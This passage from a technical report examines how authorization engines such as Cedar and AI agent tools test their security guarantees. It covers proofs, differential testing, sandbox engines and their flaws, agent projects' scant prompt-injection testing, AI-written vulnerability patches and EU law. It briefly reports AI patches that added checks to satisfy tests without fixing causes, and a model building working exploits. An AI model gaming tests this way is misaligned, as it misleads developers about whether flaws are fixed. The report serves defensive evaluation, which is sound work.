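| Elsewhere, secret | No | Yes | Deny | Deny |

The edit changes the answer only for secret files in the project. When the generator produces a request for one of these files, the test fails, and the developer can see the rules, the request and the two conflicting answers. If only one input in 100,000 matched both a permit rule and a forbid rule, the probability that none of a million inputs would reveal the mistake would be about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000.

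This works only if the generator can create such an input. Disselkoen and colleagues had three generators for the decision code, and two of them create only one rule per test. A single rule can't be both a permit and a forbid, so those two would never catch this edit. The third generator, which creates several rules at once, had not found any bugs by 2024. A team trying to save testing time might have dropped it and lost the only random test that would catch this mistake.

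The proof would not detect the edit either, because it is about the model, which has not changed. If the developer made the same edit in the model, the two programs would agree on every input and the differential test would pass, but Lean would reject the proof that a forbid rule overrides any permit rule. To get the mistake past both checks, the developer would also have to change or delete the theorem, which a reviewer could easily notice.

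### What each technique found

| Technique | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 | The validator could run forever on some inputs |
| Differential testing | 10 | The model and the Rust code accepted different IP addresses |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 | The program that tidies up rules could delete comments |

Disselkoen and colleagues found these bugs in different parts of Cedar, so the counts can't be used to rank the techniques. The random tests missed the validator bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it. If one input in a billion triggered the bug and a daily run generated a million inputs, finding it would take almost three years on average. The developers found the bug because they could not complete the proof that the validator always finishes.

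When the model and the Rust code disagree, either can be wrong. In one case, the model rejected a valid form of IPv6 address. In another, the two measured string length in different units. Both answers were defensible, because a letter such as é can be one character but two bytes. The developers dropped the string-length feature before release because they thought it would confuse more users than it helped.

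Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs the random tests missed. Three could be triggered only by inputs the generators failed to produce, three only by malformed input the generators weren't designed to create, and three were in functions the tests never called. One of the nine was in the Rust code for "in", the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group or a file to a folder. Many permission rules depend on this operator, so a mistake in its code could be serious even if every theorem about the model is true.

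### Correct decisions about the wrong request

The proofs do not cover the software that connects Cedar to an application, where researchers found several flaws in 2026. Two were in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use the engine. NVD's *CVE-2026-55772* describes one that could confuse two types of data as they passed from Java to Rust. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), the other could let untrusted input change the text of a rule. Versions 2.3.6, 3.4.1 and 4.9.0 fixed both. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes a flaw in a package that translates web requests into Cedar queries. Before version 0.3.0, a specially crafted request could bypass authorization. In cases like these, the engine can decide correctly on the input it receives while the application does something different, as happened with Docker's authorization plugins.

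A specification can also be less protective than its short description suggests. If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. Suppose the forbid rule in the example referred to a misspelled attribute that no file has. It would cause an error on every request, so Cedar would skip it and the permit rule would let the agent edit secret files. The theorem would still be true, because it applies only to forbid rules that match. Ignoring faulty rules keeps one bad rule from blocking a whole application, but ignoring a faulty forbid rule can allow requests it was meant to block.

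Cedar's validator would catch the misspelling if the user ran it with a schema, which describes the application's data. Users are responsible for writing the schema correctly. An agent tool that adopted Cedar would therefore need to refuse any rule the validator rejects, and to test after each update that it still does.

### The cost of keeping proofs up to date

Proofs need maintenance when software gains features, and Torlak (2026) measured how much in *SymCert*. SymCert is a set of verified components for analysing Cedar rules, for example to check whether a new set of rules allows anything the old set did not. Writing the models took 158 hours, and proving them correct took 505 hours. Once these were in place, five analyses for an Amazon service took less than an hour to model and seven hours to prove.

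Torlak also recorded the work for three later additions to Cedar, in person-days:

| New feature | Cedar's own model and proofs | SymCert |
|---|---|---|
| Types with a fixed list of values | 3 | A few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 26 | 8 |
| Tags on users and items | 1 | 4 |

Adding support for dates and durations took 34 days in total, partly because the developers had to resolve ambiguities in the design. Resolving them would have been useful even without a proof. But a team that releases every few days would have to hold back a feature like this while other changes went out.

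A proof's structure strongly affects how hard it is to maintain. Torlak's first attempt, in a verification language called Dafny, reached about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was fragile and hard to maintain. The replacement in Lean splits the main theorem into two more general ones, whose supporting proofs the other components can reuse. A developer new to Lean did the eight days of SymCert work on dates. By contrast, the s2n proof that broke in 2025 was tied to the data layout of another project's library.

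Amazon has kept using the method. In August 2026, the Cedar project still listed the Lean specification and the differential testing framework among its repositories. Torlak reports that the analysis service now runs in production as Rust code and that Amazon tests it against the Lean version every day.

It is less clear how much AI has reduced the effort of maintaining proofs. The notes on proof maintenance in AWS's 2024 slides include only the question "LLM?". Torlak gives the effort in person-hours and reports no help from AI, so the figures are more useful as a baseline for measuring later savings.

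AI-written proofs would suit this method well, because Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it. Amazon already uses proofs from Lean's open-source community on that basis. A wrong proof would waste time, but Lean would reject it. Lean could still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so people would have to read each theorem statement and decide whether it expresses the guarantee they want.

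*AutoCedar* (2026) measured a related use of AI, writing Cedar rules instead of proofs. A language model drafted the rules, and Cedar's verification tools returned errors and counterexamples for it to fix. In 200 cases with a reference answer, the finished rules were equivalent to the reference 89 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when the same model wrote them directly. In the other 22 cases, the finished rules still didn't match what the reference allowed and denied. A verifier can check rules only against the target it is given, and in AutoCedar somebody must first review the material that target comes from.

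## What AI tool vendors test now and what they should adopt

Few AI agent projects check the limits on their agents as thoroughly as Amazon checks Cedar. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects. Most had ordinary software tests, but only eight tested whether hostile content or prompts could turn the agent against its user.

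### What 157 agent projects test

The researchers searched GitHub for terms such as "coding agent" and "browser agent", added projects from curated lists, and kept those with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in May 2026. Each project also had to use a language model, include a runnable program, and let the model take actions such as running commands or editing files. The sample included Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

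| Type of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with planted instructions, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Security and safety tests come closest to checking isolation and permissions, but they are the rarest kind. Browser Use, which lets a model operate a web browser, has tests to check that forbidden sites stay blocked and that the tool removes password fields from its copy of a page. Such tests matter most where a web page or file could steer an agent into a harmful action. Of the projects where the researchers saw that this could happen, 97.8 percent had no security or safety tests.

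Projects more often limit what their agents can do than test those limits. Of the 148 projects whose agents can run commands, 92.6 percent had some form of approval or authorization, and 69.6 percent had a sandbox or similar isolation.

Counting files is a crude way to measure testing because a project with one security test counts the same as a project with hundreds. The researchers also did not record whether the tests worked or ran before each release. They used a language model to help find relevant files and checked the results by hand, but did not measure how often reviewers agreed. Companies may also have private tests, and closed-source tools such as Claude Code may differ from the sample. The figures are better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of how well any one vendor tests.

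### Sandbox products: late repairs and idle tests

Many agent products use a sandbox from another project, so their guarantees also depend on that project's testing and on how quickly they adopt its fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined the testing and the speed of adoption for five products in May 2026. Each relies on an engine, the program that provides the isolation.

| Product | Engine | Engine CVEs in 24 months | Engine version in the product | Public fuzzing of the engine |
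|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | Unchanged for 471 days | 18 fuzz targets, compiled but not run |
| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days | None |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 0 | Updated every one to three months | None |
| gVisor | gVisor's own | 3 | Current | Continuous |
| Daytona | runc | 4 | Current | Two targets, run by an outside service |

The CVE counts are a poor guide to which engine is safest. libkrun has no CVEs, but it also has no public fuzzing, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it, so they treat its security as unmeasured.

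Engine developers rarely caused the delays in fixing flaws. Cloud Hypervisor's developers published every advisory on the same day as the fixed version. But Arrakis still used a version from February 2025 and had missed 12 releases, including fixes for two serious flaws. A customer could have chosen Arrakis for its strong type of isolation and received an engine with known vulnerabilities.

One of those two flaws was in code that a Cloud Hypervisor fuzz target already covered. The project's CI compiled the fuzz targets on every change, which stops them from going out of date, but never ran them. An outside auditor found the flaw by hand, though running the fuzzer might not have found it.

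Daytona gets fixes promptly, but its own code starts containers in a privileged mode that switches off several of Docker's default protections. Tests of runc alone would miss this weakness because it comes from how Daytona uses runc.

### Seven practices and what each would miss

The table lists seven practices that would have prevented or shortened failures like those in browsers, containers and agent tools. Some are already routine elsewhere, and others are proposals.

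| Practice | Status | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| List every promised property, with a test for each | Amazon does this for Cedar's decisions; Dai and colleagues propose something similar for agents | A property that nobody listed |
| Test the shipped build on every supported platform | Linux vendors tested runc in their own products in 2025 | A flaw that needs a configuration nobody tried |
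| Keep a test for every past advisory, on every maintained version line | Project Zero researchers recommend regression tests for old flaws; covering every line is a proposal based on Docker's lost repair | A new route to the same result |
| Refuse when a check fails or cannot run | Docker does this for oversized requests; Claude Code has it as an option | A check that runs and gives the wrong answer |
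| Review changes to enforcement code more closely | Stone recommends more time for reviewing patches | A harmful change somewhere else |
| Release in stages and reverse quickly | Routine for Chrome; Claude Code has a slower channel | A loss of isolation that users don't notice |
| Publish an advisory for every security repair | Routine at Docker and OpenSSH; Anthropic and OpenAI have not done it every time | A flaw that nobody has found |

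### A list of promises

For an agent tool with a sandbox, one entry in the list might read:

- **Property:** No shell command, or program that it starts, can change a file outside the working folder, the temporary folder and any folders the user has added.
- **Where it applies:** macOS and Linux, with the sandbox on.
- **Exceptions:** Commands that the user has allowed to run outside the sandbox.
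- **Test:** Attempt a forbidden write in every way a shell command can write, including through links and worktrees, then check the disk.
- **Control:** The same write succeeds with the sandbox off.

Dai and colleagues recommend defining each control by the thing it protects, such as a file or password, instead of by the interface the agent uses to reach it. The same limit then applies whether the request comes from the command line, a plugin or a browser. They also recommend giving each high-risk route a test that fails when somebody removes the required control. WebKit's test did not meet that standard, because it still passed without the repair.

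A vendor can look for missing entries by going through each stage of an agent's work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and security, divides that work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. It places input filters at the perceiving stage, checks of the plan against the user's limits at planning, permission checks and sandboxes at acting, and anomaly detection at reflecting, with tamper-evident logs throughout. It also recommends that the measurements in a release gate suit the agent's intended use and include violations along the way as well as the final result. The survey proposes a way to organise tests and controls, so a vendor would still have to write the individual tests.

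While writing the list, a vendor may find that its documentation describes guarantees that its code does not enforce. It would then have to change either the documentation or the code.

### Testing what users install

Vendors should run the tests on the package that users download, once on a clean machine and once after an upgrade from the previous version. Only the upgrade test would have revealed Docker's outdated AppArmor rules, while either test could have revealed that iOS 12.4 was missing a fix.

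Each platform adds to the work. Suppose a tool has 40 properties and each test takes ten seconds. Testing them all on a clean installation and again after an upgrade takes about 13 minutes per platform, and tests on different platforms can run at the same time. Keeping suitable machines available and investigating tests that fail for harmless reasons takes more effort.

A package can pass all these tests and still contain an engine as old as Arrakis's, so the vendor also needs a script that lists the version of every component in the package and checks each one against published advisories.

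### A test for every past advisory

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decided against replaying old attacks in their comparison. They argue that a replay tests one attack rather than a class of flaws, and that most products would pass trivially because of how they are built. These are good reasons not to rank products by replays, but replays work well for a vendor checking whether a specific fix is still in its product.

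These tests belong in a separate suite that runs against every release, as Docker's lost fix showed. Claude Code had 34 CVE records by June 2026. If each became a ten-second test, the suite would take less than six minutes to run, or less than 12 for both the stable and latest channels.

The person who wrote the fix should also write the test and confirm that it fails without the fix. Anyone else may have to rely on the CVE description, which can be wrong, as OpenSSH's was.

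### Refusing when a check cannot run

If its sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and continues, so a user who misses the warning won't know they are running without isolation. Stopping would be a better default, because anyone who turned the sandbox on has asked for protection.

Security checks can also block legitimate work. One that runc added in November 2025 sometimes refused to start harmless containers on busy machines. People who meet too many false refusals are likely to turn the protection off, so vendors need to test ordinary use as carefully as attacks.

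The same rule can work as a release gate that blocks a version if a required test fails, crashes or is disabled. Unlike Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison, the gate should treat an inconclusive result as a failure. Otherwise, a version could pass because a test is broken. s2n shipped several versions while its HMAC proof was broken.

An urgent security fix can justify a release while a test for an unrelated feature is broken, because waiting for the test to be repaired would leave users exposed. The vendor could require a named person to approve the exception and set a date by which the test must run again.

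### Closer review of enforcement code

CI can require a second reviewer whenever a change touches files that enforce limits. The rule should also require developers to submit these edits separately from other changes. WebKit's two harmful edits were part of large clean-ups, and a reviewer would have been much more likely to catch them if shown only the few lines that mattered.

There is only weak evidence for using AI reviewers to save time here. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, tested them on five files, mostly permission code, from agent projects that use CI. A quality engineer had first listed eight problems in the files. In a repeat of the experiment, AI reviewers given a structured procedure fully identified 6 of 24 possible matches with this list, while those given a plain request identified 5. In a later test with 184 runs, the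 choice of model mattered more than the procedure.

The sample was only eight problems, chosen by one person who is not an expert programmer. The AI reviewers also reported dozens of other problems. AI reviewers may be useful as an additional check, but these results do not support replacing the human reviewer.

A review of selected files would still miss a change like the export feature in the hypothetical agent tool, because that change didn't alter the code that enforced the limit.

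### Staged release and quick reversal

Staged releases like Chrome's work well for crashes, which users report, and poorly for a sandbox that silently stops working.

A vendor could detect such failures by having the tool test its sandbox at startup. The tool would try to create a harmless file in a forbidden location from inside the sandbox. If the file appeared, the tool would stop and notify the vendor, who could halt the release while most users still had the old version. Anthropic's documentation already describes a similar check for users to run by hand. Such a test detects a sandbox that is off or badly broken, but not a flaw that only an unusual link or hostname triggers.

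Rolling back to an older version also brings back its flaws, so the vendor should first run the tests for past advisories on that version.

### An advisory for every repair

Users still on an old version learn from an advisory that they need to upgrade, and everyone else learns whether they were exposed. The advisory should name the property that failed, the first affected version (if known), and the first fixed version. Stating whether the flaw was a regression would also help users judge the vendor's testing.

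The main objection to publishing an advisory is that it shows attackers where to look while some users still have the flaw. AI has made this concern more serious. Anthropic gave its models 18 recent Firefox flaws, and one model, Mythos Preview, built a working demonstration for seven of them in all 50 attempts.

But staying silent protects users only if attackers can't find the repair another way. In open-source software the repair is public, and in closed software attackers can compare the old and new versions. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the flaw once most users have had time to update. Disclosure commonly comes after the repair. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a study of 312 flaws in Java software, about 86 percent of which were repaired before they were disclosed. They also found that four gVisor flaws received CVEs between 165 and 458 days after users could install the repair.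 Users who always ran the newest version were safe early, but those on older versions went without a CVE for months. For a tool that updates itself every few days, a delay of a few weeks should normally be enough.

### Whether fast releases leave enough time

Vendors can reasonably worry that these practices will slow them down, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its stricter requirements for models slow its work. For the agent tool itself, the time tests take to run is unlikely to be the obstacle. Amazon runs its full set of proofs for AWS-LC on every change, which takes half an hour. Claude Code's autumn releases were about 34 hours apart, so a test run of that length would take up about 1.5 percent of the interval.

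Tests of model behaviour take longer because they need thousands of runs. A vendor should repeat all of them when it changes the model, the model's instructions or the way the tool presents its limits to the model. It does not have to repeat all of them for other releases.

Testing these guarantees mainly takes people's time, because somebody has to state each property, find the ways around it and keep the tests up to date. A small team could start with the promises that would do the most damage if broken, such as "no code runs outside the sandbox without approval", and publish a list of the other promises it doesn't test yet.

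### Repairs written by AI

AI could save some of this labour by writing the repairs. In the studies so far, its repairs usually stopped the reported attack but were often incomplete because they left the cause in place.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws. One was in Gemini CLI, itself an agent tool, and the rest were in Linux, Chrome and three other programs. Fixing each flaw completely required changes in several parts of the code. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the models worked in three ways: writing a patch in one attempt, revising it with the help of an automatic checker, or exploring the code freely.

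The researchers combined these methods with nine sets of instructions, some of them deliberately wrong, and made 20 attempts with each combination. This produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked up the real repair, and graded the rest:

- 26.0 percent fixed the flaw without harming anything else.
- 20.1 percent fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
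- 53.9 percent left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both.

Correct guidance raised the share of clean repairs only to 31 percent, while wrong guidance lowered it to 15 percent. Each attempt cost $2 to $3, so a clean repair cost roughly $9 on average, excluding the cost of identifying which patches were clean.

More than a third of the patches that graders counted as fixing the flaw were fragile, because they only blocked the way to the dangerous code. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often escaped certain characters in the input, which marks them as plain text, instead of replacing the component that could run the input. Mierczuk and colleagues also found added checks that satisfied the tests without addressing the cause. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Hoodlet as saying that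 only about 17 percent of the cleanest group held up once fragile patches were excluded. He probably meant 17 percent of all patches, since the cleanest group was 26 percent of the total and removing a third of it leaves about 17 percent.

### Objections to the 1Password study

The study drew heavy criticism. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which objected that some instructions specified the wrong repair or forbade testing, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) that blocked the supplied attack, but accepted that this figure greatly overstates the share of complete repairs.

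Trail of Bits has its own interest in the question. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which Trail of Bits engineers, working with AI, submitted 64 proposed changes and 51 reports to 19 open-source projects in a week. That is impressive output for skilled people with good tools, but it does not show how many of the repairs were complete.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists earlier research that the 1Password paper overlooked and arithmetic errors in the paper itself. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) objects that, by the 1Password paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects. This is a serious fault in the method, but missed defects make bad patches look good, so the fault would suggest that fewer than 26 percent of the patches were clean.

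Two other studies found the same gap between stopping an attack and repairing its cause:

| Patches | Stopped the reported attack or crash | Passed a stricter check | The stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, two models | 86%, by Trail of Bits' count | 26% | Two AI graders, with people reviewing disagreements |
| Northwestern University, newest Claude model tested | About 90% | About 61% | Tests that the project's maintainers wrote for the real repair |
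| University of Maryland, best three agents | Over 97% | About half | More attacks, plus normal inputs and existing tests |

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the Northwestern results, which cover 112 real flaws. Telling the AI how to build and test the program raised its success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points. Some of 1Password's failures may therefore be due to a poor working setup, as Trail of Bits argued.

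For *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues at Maryland (2026) chose flaws whose cause was away from the place where the program crashed, so the agents' success rate is probably lower than it would be for typical flaws. They also moved old flaws into newer code, because about a quarter of the agents' patches in an existing benchmark closely resembled the developers' own repairs, which the models may have memorised. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

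Strict tests can also reject valid repairs. *cve bench* (2026) reports that five of its security tests did so, and that correcting them raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points. People make incomplete repairs too, including at Docker and runc, so the useful comparison would be with human developers working on the same flaws. The models named in these studies predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do considerably better.

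Whoever writes the repair, a vendor should close a report only when the repair passes tests for both the reported attack and the broken property, and ordinary tasks still work. 1Password reports that Anthropic recommended checking repairs by running the code, instead of only reading it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers. If an AI writes the repair, someone else should write or at least check the test, because a model that gets the cause wrong is likely to repeat the mistake in the test.

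### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Some of these practices are becoming law in the European Union. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers software that companies supply commercially in the EU, along with any remote processing that the product needs to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. So it probably applies to agent tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and to at least part of the service that runs their models.

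Under the text adopted in 2024, the first major duty began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Breaking the main duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

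From that date, manufacturers must test the security of their products effectively and regularly, and fix flaws without delay. Where technically feasible, they must also deliver security updates separately from new features. This could be difficult for vendors of agent tools, whose releases often mix the two. The Act does not define "regularly" as every release, so a vendor that ships every other day could release many versions between tests and still argue that it complies.

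The Act is stricter about disclosure. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected product. In justified cases, it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. This addresses the objection that disclosure helps attackers, without letting the manufacturer withhold the information permanently. If this duty had been in force in March 2026, Anthropic would probably have had to disclose the hostname flaw.

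The Act treats some updates as a "substantial modification", after which the manufacturer has to show again that the product complies. An update counts if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. A security repair that only reduces risk normally does not count. The main duties apply to products on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards, but the reporting duty covers them either way.

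This rule works best for changes that a vendor knows are important, such as giving the agent a new kind of access. A developer who breaks the sandbox while tidying up code has also affected the product's compliance, but has no reason to classify the change that way. A vendor that tests every release against its list of promised properties would find the problem before shipping.
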